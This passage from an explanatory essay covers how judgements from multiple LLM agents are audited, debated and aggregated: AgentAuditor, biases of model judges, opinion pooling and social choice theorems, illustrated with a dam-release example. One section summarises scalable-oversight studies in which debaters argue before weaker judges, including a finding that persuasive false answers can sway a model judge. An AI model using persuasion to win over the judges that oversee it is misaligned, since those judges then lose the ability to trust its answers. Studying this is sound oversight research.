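Building a full graph may be unnecessary when agents solve the same problem step by step. They often agree for several steps and then diverge, so a judge can concentrate on the point where they separate. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system called AgentAuditor around this idea. It works as follows:

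1. The system splits each agent's reasoning into short steps, such as one calculation or one factual statement.
2. It arranges the steps in a tree. If an agent's next step is similar enough in meaning to one already there, the two share a place. Otherwise the tree gets a new branch.
3. It finds each divergence point, where the tree splits into two or more branches.
4. A language model, the auditor, reads the shared steps before the split and the next few steps on each branch. It checks the facts and arithmetic, the logic, the conditions of the problem and any added assumptions, and prefers concise reasoning.
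5. The system follows the branch that the auditor chooses until it reaches the next split or a final answer. It can keep several branches open in case an early choice was wrong, and compare their answers at the end.

In one problem, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8, so the friends need 36/12 = 3 cheese pizzas and 24/8 = 3 pepperoni pizzas, or six in all. One agent added the cheese and pepperoni slices together before converting them into pizzas, and another counted the host, Kate, as a seventh eater. The auditor rejected both steps and accepted the third agent's correct answer.

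Step 2 merges repeated reasoning, so three agents that make the same mistake produce one branch. The auditor still sees how many agents support each branch and may follow that number instead of the evidence. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the auditor on pairs of right and wrong branches, balanced so that the number of supporters did not indicate which branch was right.

They applied AgentAuditor to the output of four existing multi-agent systems on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. On average it was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. A language model that read the agents' full answers and picked one did no better than voting overall. The gap was widest on questions where most agents were wrong but at least one was right. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, and AMC contains competition problems:

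| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, only a minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, only a minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge reading full answers | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

At the GSM8K rates, AgentAuditor beats voting if the minority is right on more than one question for every 24 where the majority is right. The ordinary judge beats voting only if the minority is right on more than about three questions for every two where the majority is right, which is very unlikely in a competent group. The AMC figures are much less certain. They are consistent with nine right answers out of 11 for AgentAuditor and eight out of 11 for the judge, so the difference may be one question.

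Part of AgentAuditor's advantage comes from training on questions like those in the tests, since the vote and the ordinary judge had no such training. Yang and colleagues tested the auditor with and without it on two sets of general questions. The tree helped even without training, but training accounted for much of the gain. On MuSiQue, where an answer requires several facts, voting scored 29.8%, the untrained auditor 32.3% and the trained one 34.2%. On TriviaQA, the scores were 59.9%, 60.9% and 63.4%.

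Choosing between agents' answers can't help when every agent is wrong. On MuSiQue, 83% of the vote's errors were on questions that none of the three agents answered correctly. The trained auditor corrected 65% of the other errors.

All the tests used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. The gains were also smaller with stronger models. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor added 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which already scored over 92% by voting. Stronger models might still benefit on harder problems, but these experiments do not test that.

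### Who draws the graph and sets the scores

In every automated system described here, a language model determines which arguments attack which, how strong they are, or which branch to follow. Its errors can affect the verdict as much as the agents' errors can.

People find even the first of these tasks difficult. For *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026), Cunningham, Cross and colleagues asked experts on EU politics to label 481 pairs of arguments from the European Parliament as attack, support or neither. The experts' agreement ranged from fair to moderate (Cohen's kappa from 0.30 to 0.54). Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the final labels 74% of the time. At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would label every link in a ten-link graph correctly only about 5% of the time. A single wrong label can greatly change a claim's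 strength. In the DF-QuAD example, mistaking the attacker for a supporter would raise it from 0.60 to 0.96.

The scores are unstable too. Freedman and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to score several paraphrases of the same argument. The scores had an average variance of 0.013, or a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the attacker's score of 0.6 moved by that much, the claim's final score would range from about 0.55 to 0.66. Extra training on paraphrases cut the variance to between 0.005 and 0.006. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal confidence instead of a number it writes, adjusting the scores with the probabilities the model assigned to its words as it extracted the arguments. Those probabilities measure how confidently the model read the debate, not whether the arguments in it are true.

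Judges can also be biased towards features that have nothing to do with quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models could favour longer answers and whichever answer they read first. It also found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. This is a reasonable argument for using model judges on matters of taste, but it does not show that they can tell which of two technical arguments is correct.

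The order of the options still matters in newer systems. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the branches without changing their content, the trained auditor changed 11.9% of its decisions on MuSiQue and 6.1% on TriviaQA. Its overall accuracy hardly changed because the improvements and errors this introduced roughly cancelled out. They regard this as evidence that the auditor does not rely on position. That is fair for an average over many questions, but any single decision may still depend on the order. An operator making one decision should therefore run the comparison in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a sign that the auditor cannot tell which argument is stronger.

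### Persuasive arguments and true ones

Some tests of argument graphs do not distinguish convincing arguments from true ones. In the debates that Han and colleagues used, the answer counted as right was often the side that had won over an audience. In one debate about allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the side in favour gained 19 points of support and the side against lost 4. Qnt-Arg predicted the winner correctly after weakening two of the losing side's arguments in its graph, partly on the grounds that emotional anecdotes might not convert undecided voters. A system that does this well can predict what persuades people, but its predictions are not evidence about whether sport should allow the drugs.

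In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one model defend a true answer and another defend a persuasive false one. A model acting as judge sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence.

Supporters of debate reply that a lie is harder to defend when an opponent can expose it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two strong models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it, while a weaker judge who could not read the story chose between the answers. Model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. Selecting for more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. But software checked the debaters' quotations against the story, so judges could see which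 ones were genuine.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate again helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. On tasks without such a gap, including mathematics and logic, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. It did better than a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. More persuasive debaters also improved the judges' accuracy, but by less than in earlier studies.

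These experiments suggest that debate protects against persuasion mainly when the judge can check what the debaters cite. At the dam, software should therefore confirm the readings the agents cite, and when they were taken, before anyone scores an argument about the rain. A fluent explanation that cites no reading should keep a low score, even if every agent finds it convincing.

Checking citations cannot determine how strong an argument about values is. Suppose A gives "overtopping would be a disaster" a strength of 0.8 and "a release would ruin the farmland" a strength of 0.6, while C gives them 0.6 and 0.8. DF-QuAD then scores the claim "release water" at 0.60 for A and 0.40 for C. If a separate judge sets the strengths, the judge's values decide the case, even though the result looks like an assessment of evidence. AgentAuditor would have the same problem at a branching point where A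 and C differ only about the farmland, because it assumes that one branch is correct.

The operator can avoid this by calculating the graph separately with each agent's scores, as Bench-Capon does with each audience's ranking. Even then, a score of 0.8 for the danger of overtopping combines how likely overtopping is with how bad it would be. It is clearer to use the graph for factual claims, such as whether the rain feed is working and how far the water would spread, and to let each agent revise its credence based on the result. The agents' losses from release can then stay outside the graph as separate numbers.

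## Combining different beliefs and different values into one choice

Weighing arguments can change what the agents believe, but the operator still has five credences and five losses from release. To decide, the operator has to merge the credences into one probability and the losses into one measure of how bad a release would be. There are several defensible ways to do each, and they do not all lead to the same advice at the dam.

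### Pooling probabilities

Opinion pooling combines several agents' probabilities into one. Linear pooling takes their weighted average:

p = Σ wᵢpᵢ.

Logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling, works on each possible state in turn. It raises each agent's probability to the power of that agent's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them so that all the states add up to 1. For a yes-or-no question, this amounts to averaging the log odds:

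ln(p / (1 − p)) = Σ wᵢ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)).

The weights add up to 1 in both formulas. They could reflect the agents' track records, but equal weights make the comparison simpler:

| Credences pooled | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| All five agents | 0.304 | 0.230 |
| A to D only | 0.375 | 0.368 |

The linear and logarithmic pools are nearly equal for agents A to D, but including E's credence of 0.02 lowers the logarithmic pool almost twice as much as the linear one. On the log-odds scale, a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 is about as large as a fall from 0.50 to 0.33. If one agent gives a credence of exactly 0, the logarithmic pool is 0 whatever the others think. An operator who uses the logarithmic pool therefore has more reason to look for broken agents before pooling.

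Logarithmic pooling handles new evidence better than linear pooling because its result doesn't depend on whether the agents update before or after their beliefs are pooled. Suppose a radar image arrives that is twice as likely before heavy rain as before a dry night, and agents A to D all accept that figure. With linear pooling, the operator gets a probability of heavy rain of 0.545 by pooling first and then updating, but 0.533 if each agent updates before the operator pools. With logarithmic pooling, the operator gets 0.538 in either order. If the average loss from release were 0.54, an operator using linear pooling would release or hold depending on which step came first.

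*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) proves that only logarithmic pooling has this advantage. Suppose the group adopts the agents' beliefs whenever they all hold the same ones, and its probabilities never jump when theirs change slightly. If the group's beliefs must also follow Bayes' rule when everyone learns the same fact, the pooling rule must be logarithmic. The proof excludes problems with only two states, where learning a fact either changes nothing or settles the question. It covers the radar example, which has four states because it may or may not rain and the image may or may not appear.

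Linear pooling has an advantage over logarithmic pooling when the operator divides a state into finer ones, because the pooled probability of the original state doesn't change. Suppose two agents both give heavy rain a probability of 0.50. One gives 0.40 to heavy rain before midnight and 0.10 to heavy rain after, and the other gives 0.10 before and 0.40 after. The linear pool is 0.50 however finely the operator divides heavy rain. The logarithmic pool is 0.50 if the only states are heavy rain and no heavy rain, but 0.44 if the operator counts early and late rain as separate states.

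Dietrich replies that even linear pooling loses this advantage in practice, because people who become aware of more possibilities also revise their old beliefs. An agent asked separately about early and late rain might likewise give them a higher total probability than an agent asked about rain in general would give. Logarithmic pooling seems the better choice for the dam once the operator has excluded E's credence, because new readings arrive all night and the list of states can stay fixed.

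### Losing independence that every agent accepts

Pooling can also create a connection between two events that every agent considers unrelated. Suppose B and D both believe that heavy rain has no effect on whether the dam's gates stick:

| | Heavy rain | Gates stick | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.180 |
| Linear pool | 0.425 | 0.20 | 0.1025 |

If heavy rain and stuck gates were independent in the pooled model, the chance of both would be 0.425 × 0.20 = 0.085, not 0.1025. After heavy rain, the pooled chance of stuck gates rises from 20% to 24%, because heavy rain supports D's model over B's and D also assigns a higher probability to stuck gates.

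The connection is reasonable if an agent that is right about the rain is more likely to be right about the gates. If the two skills are unrelated, the operator should pool the agents' probabilities for the rain and the gates separately and then multiply the results, which gives 0.085. Logarithmic pooling would preserve the independence in this table, but it can fail to do so when the states are divided more finely. For example, the two agents might disagree about the timing of the rain, as above, but only on nights when the gates stick.

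### When agents should not agree to disagree

Pooling also ignores what the operator could infer from the reports. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) shows this with an urn. Suppose one ball in ten is white, and two agents each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. The question is whether the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. An agent that drew white gives "even" a credence of 0.10, because the number is even only if the other agent also drew white.

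If both drew white, both report 0.10, and both pooling methods return 0.10. But an operator who knows the set-up can work out from the two reports that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even. Agents that hear each other's reports can work this out too, and both should raise their credence to 1.

Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem applies to two agents who start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either sees any private evidence, and who update by Bayes' rule. If their current credences are common knowledge, those credences must be equal, even if the agents don't know each other's evidence. Common knowledge means that each agent knows both credences, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

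If B stays at 0.25 and D at 0.60 after a full exchange, at least one of these assumptions must be false. AI models with different training may well have different priors, so a lasting disagreement does not prove that either agent is irrational. The theorem is also no reason to push agents towards the same number. Sharing the radar image deals with a gap in information more directly.

### Harsanyi's theorem

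For values, the best-known result is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It uses utilities, numbers that express how good each outcome is, so a loss at the dam is a negative utility. Harsanyi assumed that the members of a group agree on all the probabilities and that both the members and the group maximise expected utility. He also assumed that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Under these conditions, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

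1. If every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group. The group's value for an option can therefore depend only on the members' expected utilities.
2. Suppose a fair coin decides between options x and y. Each member's expected utility is then halfway between its utilities for x and y.
3. The group also maximises expected utility, so its value for the coin toss is halfway between its values for x and y.
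4. The same reasoning applies to any other odds. Only a weighted sum plus a constant always behaves this way.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Dietrich notes that they could be zero or negative unless the group must also share the members' unanimous preferences. Harsanyi saw his result as support for utilitarianism, the view that the right choice produces the most total well-being. That interpretation remains controversial, because a number that describes how someone chooses between gambles may not measure how well that person's life goes.

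### The problem of scale

Utilities have no natural unit. If the operator multiplies all of A's losses by ten, A gives the same advice in every situation, but its losses count ten times as much in a sum of the agents' utilities. A rule that counts every agent equally therefore needs a common scale, and in the dam example the choice of scale reverses the decision.

With the loss from overtopping set to 1 for every agent, the five-agent averages favour holding, as before (0.304 against 0.32). The operator could instead set the loss from release to 1. Overtopping would then be 5 for A and E, and 2.5 for B, C and D, with an average of 3.5. The group would release at any credence above 1/3.5 = 0.286, so it would now release, even though no agent's beliefs or values have changed.

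Setting the loss from release to 1 gives A and E twice the weight of the others, because they consider overtopping five times as bad as a release instead of two and a half times. Another method gives every agent's losses the same variance across the possible outcomes, so that no agent counts for more just because its numbers are more spread out. The philosophers William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord have defended this approach. The table applies it to three equally weighted outcomes, which are no damage, a release and an overtopping:

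| Common scale | Weight of A and E compared with B, C and D | Release above | Advice at 0.304 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtopping = 1 | 1 | 0.320 | Hold |
| Release = 1 | 2 | 0.286 | Release |
| Equal variance | 0.95 | 0.322 | Hold |

Any scale based on a list of outcomes depends on what the list includes. Suppose the operator adds complete collapse of the dam to the list and sets the worst outcome to 1 for every agent. If A and E consider collapse four times as bad as overtopping and the others consider it twice as bad, the threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.35, even if nobody thinks the dam could collapse tonight.

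Using a familiar unit such as money or hectares of farmland does not avoid the problem. An operator who measures everything in flooded hectares is assuming that a flooded hectare is equally bad for every agent, which A and C may disagree about.

The choice among these three scales does not change tonight's advice. Without E's credence, the pooled chance of rain is 0.375 or 0.368, and both are above every threshold in the table. The operator can run the same check on other decisions and treat the choice of scale as a serious problem only when it changes the advice.

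### Bargaining and a moral parliament

Bargaining avoids a common scale by measuring each agent's gain against what would happen without an agreement. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option that maximises the product of these gains:

Π (uᵢ − dᵢ),

where uᵢ is agent i's expected utility from the option and dᵢ is its expected utility from the fallback. Multiplying one agent's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the best option stays the same.

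Suppose A and C accept a credence of 0.375. Releasing is then better than holding by 0.175 for A and worse by 0.025 for C. C therefore has no reason to accept a release if holding is the fallback, and A has no reason to accept holding if a release is the fallback. So in a yes-or-no decision, whoever sets the fallback may also determine the outcome.

Bargaining is more useful when the agents can combine several issues. Suppose the operator can release the water and also repair the fields, and repairs that lower the value of the outcome by x on A's scale raise it by 2x on C's. If the fallback is to hold the water, Nash's rule sets x to maximise (0.175 − x)(2x − 0.025), so x is about 0.094. A then gains 0.081 and C gains 0.163. C's gain is twice A's only because of the scales, so it does not show that C got the better deal.

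The fallback also gives agents a reason to be dishonest. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that a party can exaggerate how well it would do without an agreement to get better terms. The dam's advisers cannot walk away and build their own dam, so the operator would have to choose any fallback, and it would not reflect the advisers' bargaining power.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a moral parliament for someone unsure which ethical theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate and vote. An operator could use the same idea for agents with different values. With one delegate per agent and an agreed credence of 0.375, A and E would vote to release and lose three to two. But if the parliament also decides how much water farms will get next month, C could support the release in return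 for A's vote on irrigation.

Such trades let an agent give up what matters little to it for what matters more, so nobody has to compare A's losses with C's. But the result depends on the agenda and the voting rules, and a majority could ignore a minority whose votes it never needs. In one of Bostrom's versions, the delegates negotiate as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, so even a small group has something to trade.

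For a single urgent decision, an explicit scale is easier to audit than a negotiation among language models. A parliament makes more sense when the operator will face many decisions and can honour the trades its members make across them.

### Adjusting the weights to the context

The operator might want to give a moral theory less weight when the situation makes it unreliable. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, show that this can overturn a unanimous judgement. In their example, a firefighting robot can save either scarce insulin in the left room of a burning hospital or an unconscious patient in the right room. One theory judges each act by its consequences, while the other normally follows rules and considers consequences when the rules fall short. Both prefer the left room:

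| | Score, left room | Weight, left room | Score, right room | Weight, right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging each act | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Usually following rules | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.20 | | 2.61 | |

The robot goes to the right room, although both theories score the left room one point higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the group to prefer an option that every member strictly prefers. Szabo and Modgil prove that the same can happen with a broad class of methods that adjust the weights separately for each action.

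Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within subgroups reverses when the subgroups are combined. In a case at the University of California, Berkeley, most of the largest departments admitted women at a higher rate than men, but women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Szabo and Modgil conclude that violating the Pareto principle may be acceptable here, because the original scores ignore the context.

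The robot example also depends on the scale of the scores. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, but the totals become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so the robot goes left. A shift like this cannot affect the choice when both actions use the same weights. The violation is therefore hard to defend unless the scores have a meaningful zero and a common unit. The dam operator can avoid the problem by adjusting an unreliable credence directly and using the same value weights for both options.

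### Agreement for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. When agents differ in both beliefs and values, even a unanimous preference can be misleading. Consider a bet between two agents:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Credence in state 1 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | +10 | −12 | 0.8 | +5.6 |
| Agent 2 | −12 | +10 | 0.2 | +5.6 |
| Average utility | −1 | −1 | | |

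Each agent believes it has a 0.8 probability of winning the bet, so each expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 and wants to bet. But in either state one agent gains 10 and the other loses 12, so if the group averages their utilities, the bet lowers the average by 1 whatever probabilities the group uses.

Unequal weights help only if they favour one agent's values and beliefs together. Suppose the group gives agent 1's utility a weight of w and state 1 a credence of q. The bet is then worth

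11(2w − 1)(2q − 1) − 1

to the group. With w = 0.5 or q = 0.5, this is −1. Now suppose the loser pays 39 instead of 12. Each agent still expects to gain 0.2, so the bet is still unanimous. If the group's credence stays between the agents' 0.2 and 0.8, it can accept the bet only by adopting one agent's credence almost exactly and giving that agent's utility more than 99% of the weight. As the loss approaches 40, that weight approaches 100%.

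Mongin proved a general result of this kind in 1995. If a group maximises expected utility and follows every unanimous strict preference, then under some technical conditions it must take either its probabilities or its utilities from a single member. If the group must also be indifferent when all its members are, and side with any member who has a preference when nobody objects, no solution exists.

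Mongin calls the kind of agreement in the bet "spurious unanimity". He imagines a poor country deciding whether to accept a free bridge to a richer neighbour. Some citizens welcome the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life. Others want to keep the old ways, and expect the bridge to make life more convenient but change little else. Everyone supports the bridge, but the two groups cannot both be right about what it will do. Mongin argues that their unanimity gives an outside decision-maker no reason to build it, although other considerations might.

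Mongin extends the argument to cases in which everyone knows the consequences. Suppose the bridge will certainly bring both convenience and the end of the old ways, and each group wants only one of these but thinks the deal is worthwhile. He again denies that their agreement is binding. This version is less convincing, because most fair trades work this way. In the bargain at the dam, A gets the release and C gets the repairs, and both can gain without either being mistaken.

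The operator should therefore check what each agent expects to happen even when the vote is unanimous, because agents who give the same advice can differ widely in both beliefs and values. Suppose one agent gives heavy rain a credence of 0.05 and rates a release as 0.10 times as bad as overtopping, while another has 0.55 and 0.60. Both advise holding. If overtopping is set to 1 for both agents, the averages also favour holding, because the average credence of 0.30 is below the threshold of 0.35. If the release is set to 1 instead, the threshold is only 0.17, and the averages favour a release, against both agents' advice.

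### Limiting the Pareto principle to shared beliefs

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, avoid the impossibility by weakening the Pareto principle. Their condition requires the group to be indifferent between two options when every member is, but only if all members agree on the probabilities of the events that determine what each option produces. The two agents disagree about which state will occur, so the group doesn't have to favor the bet just because they both want to make it.

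Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a duel in which each of two gentlemen assigns a utility of 1 to winning, −5 to losing and 0 to not fighting. If each is 85% sure he will win, each expects a utility of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 from fighting. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the two men's agreement is no argument for the duel, not that it should be stopped. They cite an earlier example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which every expert prefers one option but the experts' average utilities and probabilities favour another. Raiffa thought the option favoured by the averages was the right one.

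Gilboa and colleagues prove that a group that maximises expected utility meets their condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities. This supports averaging both numbers at the dam. But the theorem does not rule out negative weights or a dictator, so the operator has to exclude those separately.

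Dietrich objects that agreement on a probability can be spurious. Suppose two agents are both almost certain that a levee will hold, one because it believes the engineers called the levee safe and were right, the other because it believes they called it unsafe and were wrong. The restricted condition treats the levee's safety as settled, even though the agents' reasons contradict each other.

He therefore requires the group to respect unanimity only when the members share all their beliefs. Together with Bayesian updating and continuity, this requirement leads the group to average values linearly and pool beliefs logarithmically. He compares the two approaches in a version of the duel where the second gentleman may have a superior weapon and does not mind losing. The first gentleman assigns a utility of 1 to winning and −5 to losing, and the second assigns 1 to winning and 0 to losing.

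At first, the group values a duel at about −0.75 with either pooling method. Then everyone learns that gentleman 2 has no superior weapon. With logarithmic pooling, the value rises to 0.01, as Bayes' rule requires. With linear pooling, updating the group's old probabilities gives 0.08, but pooling the two men's new probabilities gives −0.19. A group that pools linearly could therefore plan to fight if it gets this news and then refuse when the news arrives.

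The operator therefore has to choose between respecting more of the agents' unanimous preferences and updating consistently. Dietrich conjectures that a group can do both only by taking all its beliefs from one member. When the operator expects new readings before the decision, consistent updating seems more important, because a reversal could waste water or leave too little time to open the gates.

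Giving every agent the same forecast does not always prevent spurious agreement either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes two politicians, Ann and Bob, who both think the chance of state A is between 20% and 80%. A reform gives Ann +30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives Bob the reverse. The status quo gives both 0. Ann's expected gain from the reform is 10 if the chance of state A is 80%, and Bob's is 10 if it is 20%, so neither is willing to say that the status quo is at least as good. But in either state, the reform leaves them worse off by an average of 20.

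Kurata and Nakamura prove that a group that always respects such shared reservations must ignore some members' values, unless all members have the same single probability. If agents report ranges of probabilities, the operator should therefore ask each agent which probability in its range its objection depends on.

### Letting the agents bet

Critch takes the opposite approach and accepts the bet. He considers two parties that build a machine to act for both of them, and asks what its policy must be if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. Each party judges the policy by its own beliefs. After observing o, the machine must choose the action that maximises

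w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂].

Here w is a party's starting weight, P(o) is the probability it gave to what the machine observed, and E[U] is the utility it now expects from the action.

The machine evaluates each party's interests using that party's beliefs and shifts weight towards the party that predicted better. Suppose both start with a weight of 0.5 and gave an observation probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying each party's weight by its probability gives 0.40 and 0.10, which rescale to new weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A second such observation makes the weights about 0.94 and 0.06. With the starting weights, accepting the bet above is worth 0.5 × 5.6 + 0.5 × 5.6 = 5.6 under this approach, while averaging the utilities gives −1.

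In Critch's main example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects a utility of 27, compared with 20 from an equal split. No fixed weights on their utilities could produce a policy that both value so highly.

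In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) derive Harsanyi's weighted sum as the special case in which both parties have the same beliefs. The parties' predictions are then always equally good, so the weights never change. Critch and Russell also assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. By Aumann's theorem, perfectly rational parties can do so only if they started with different priors.

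The argument for allowing such bets is that both parties want them. If two countries each expect a shared machine to favour the other, they may build rival machines instead. Sharing becomes more attractive if each expects to benefit from the machine's policy. Critch therefore thinks the parties have to accept the shifting weights if they want these gains.

One objection to such bets is that being better at forecasting doesn't make a party's interests more important. If two parties bet a cake on its colour, for example, guessing correctly doesn't make the winner more deserving of it. The loser may also want to abandon the agreement, and Critch and Russell acknowledge that the approach depends on both sides honouring it after their bets are settled. Parties may also lie about their beliefs. Finally, the theorem allows one party to start with a weight of 0, so it can't show that an agreement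 is fair.

At the dam, the method could give most of the influence to E, the agent whose rain feed has stopped. Suppose the five agents start with equal weights and report tonight's credences on each of ten successive nights, all of them dry. E gives a 0.98 probability to each night being dry, so its share rises from 20% to 89%. Its view of the farmland would then dominate the decision because of a broken feed. One night of heavy rain would sharply reduce E's share, but by then the dam might have overtopped.

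Bets also require each party to risk something of their own. Alice and Bob can each agree to risk losing some cake, but agents A and C are advisers, and the farmers downstream have not agreed to let a radar image determine how much their fields count. Critch's theorem is therefore more useful for writing a contract between a machine's owners than for settling a disagreement between advisers about other people's losses.

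### Consensus through mutual respect

Agents can also settle a dispute by adjusting their own views in light of how much they respect one another. In the Lehrer–Wagner model, which the philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner developed from earlier work, each agent divides one unit of weight among all the agents, including itself. It then replaces its own number with the weighted average of everyone's numbers. In matrix form, one round is

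v ← Wv,

where v lists the agents' numbers and each row of W holds one agent's weights. The agents repeat this until the numbers stop changing. Under weak conditions, they all reach the same number.

Suppose A puts the loss from release at 0.20 and C at 0.40. A gives itself a weight of 0.7 and C 0.3, while C gives itself 0.8 and A 0.2:

| Round | A's loss from release | C's loss from release |
|---|---|---|
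| Start | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Limit | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Lehrer argued that an agent who respects others but refuses to average is being dogmatic, since refusing amounts to giving everyone else a weight of zero. Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, reply that this argument works only against someone who already accepts the model. An agent can respect another's judgement and still reasonably keep its own view of the evidence. They also ask why agents should use an ordinary average rather than, for example, a geometric one. The model provides no basis for that choice without an account of what the weights measure.

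Repeated rounds are another weakness when the question is factual. After the first few, the agents have probably considered one another's information, and Martini and colleagues warn that further rounds may only add bias and reward stubbornness. If C raised the weight it gives itself from 0.8 to 0.95, the final number would move from 0.32 to 0.37 without any new argument from C. In a forecast, that shift could take the group further from the truth.

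Martini and colleagues think the model is more promising for preferences and for ethical or aesthetic values. One reason to agree is that a dispute about farmland has no correct number that the average could miss. Respect for another agent's priorities can also be a reason to move towards them, whereas respect for a forecaster should depend on evidence of accuracy. But stubborn agents still gain influence in disputes about values, so the operator should limit how much weight an agent can give itself.

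They also distinguish consensus from compromise. In a consensus, the agents adopt the final number as their own view, while in a compromise they accept a procedure but may keep their original views. If the operator collects the weights and does the multiplication for A and C, the resulting 0.32 is only a compromise. The record should still show that A would have chosen 0.20 and C 0.40, unless both independently give the new figure when the operator asks them again.

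## What social choice theory says about these methods

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' judgements into one decision. Its best-known results are impossibility theorems, which list a few properties that a fair or rational method should have and prove that no method can have them all. The operator can use them to see which of these properties each method described so far lacks.

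### A majority cycle

Suppose the operator could also release half as much water. Agents A, B and C agree that a half release would do half the damage of a full one, but disagree about how often heavy rain would still overtop the dam. A puts this at 50%, B at 10% and C at 70%. A's expected loss from a half release is therefore 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.25.

| Agent | Full release | Half release | Hold | Ranking |
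|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Full, half, hold |
| B | 0.40 | 0.225 | 0.25 | Half, hold, full |
| C | 0.40 | 0.445 | 0.35 | Hold, full, half |
| Average | 0.333 | 0.307 | 0.300 | Hold, half, full |

A and C prefer a full release to a half release, A and B prefer a half release to holding, and B and C prefer holding to a full release. Whichever option the operator picks, two of the three agents prefer another one. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, in which the majority preferences are circular even though each agent's own ranking is consistent.

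In a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If the agents first vote between a full and a half release, full wins and then loses to holding. If they first vote between half and holding, half wins and then loses to full.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about methods that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He set four conditions:

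- The method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
- If every agent prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the agents rank those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. In a dictatorship, whenever one particular agent prefers one option to another, so does the group. A simpler argument shows why equal treatment fails. Suppose the group has three agents, and the method treats all agents alike and all options alike.

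1. The group may look only at the two options it is comparing, so a two-to-one split must always have the same effect. The group sides with the two, sides with the one, or declares a tie.
2. If it sides with the two, the rankings in the table produce a cycle. If it sides with the one, they produce the reverse cycle.
3. If it declares a tie, suppose A ranks the options full, half, hold, while B ranks them half, full, hold, and C ranks them full, hold, half. The agents split two to one on full against half, and again on half against hold, so the group counts both pairs as tied. Full and hold must then tie as well, but all three agents prefer full to hold.

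Arrow proved that unequal treatment does not help either, unless one agent decides everything.

Most voting rules give up the independence condition, and they do so in different ways. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z:

| Voters | Ranking |
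|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z |
| 4 | X, Z, Y |
| 9 | Y, Z, X |
| 4 | Z, X, Y |
| 2 | Z, Y, X |

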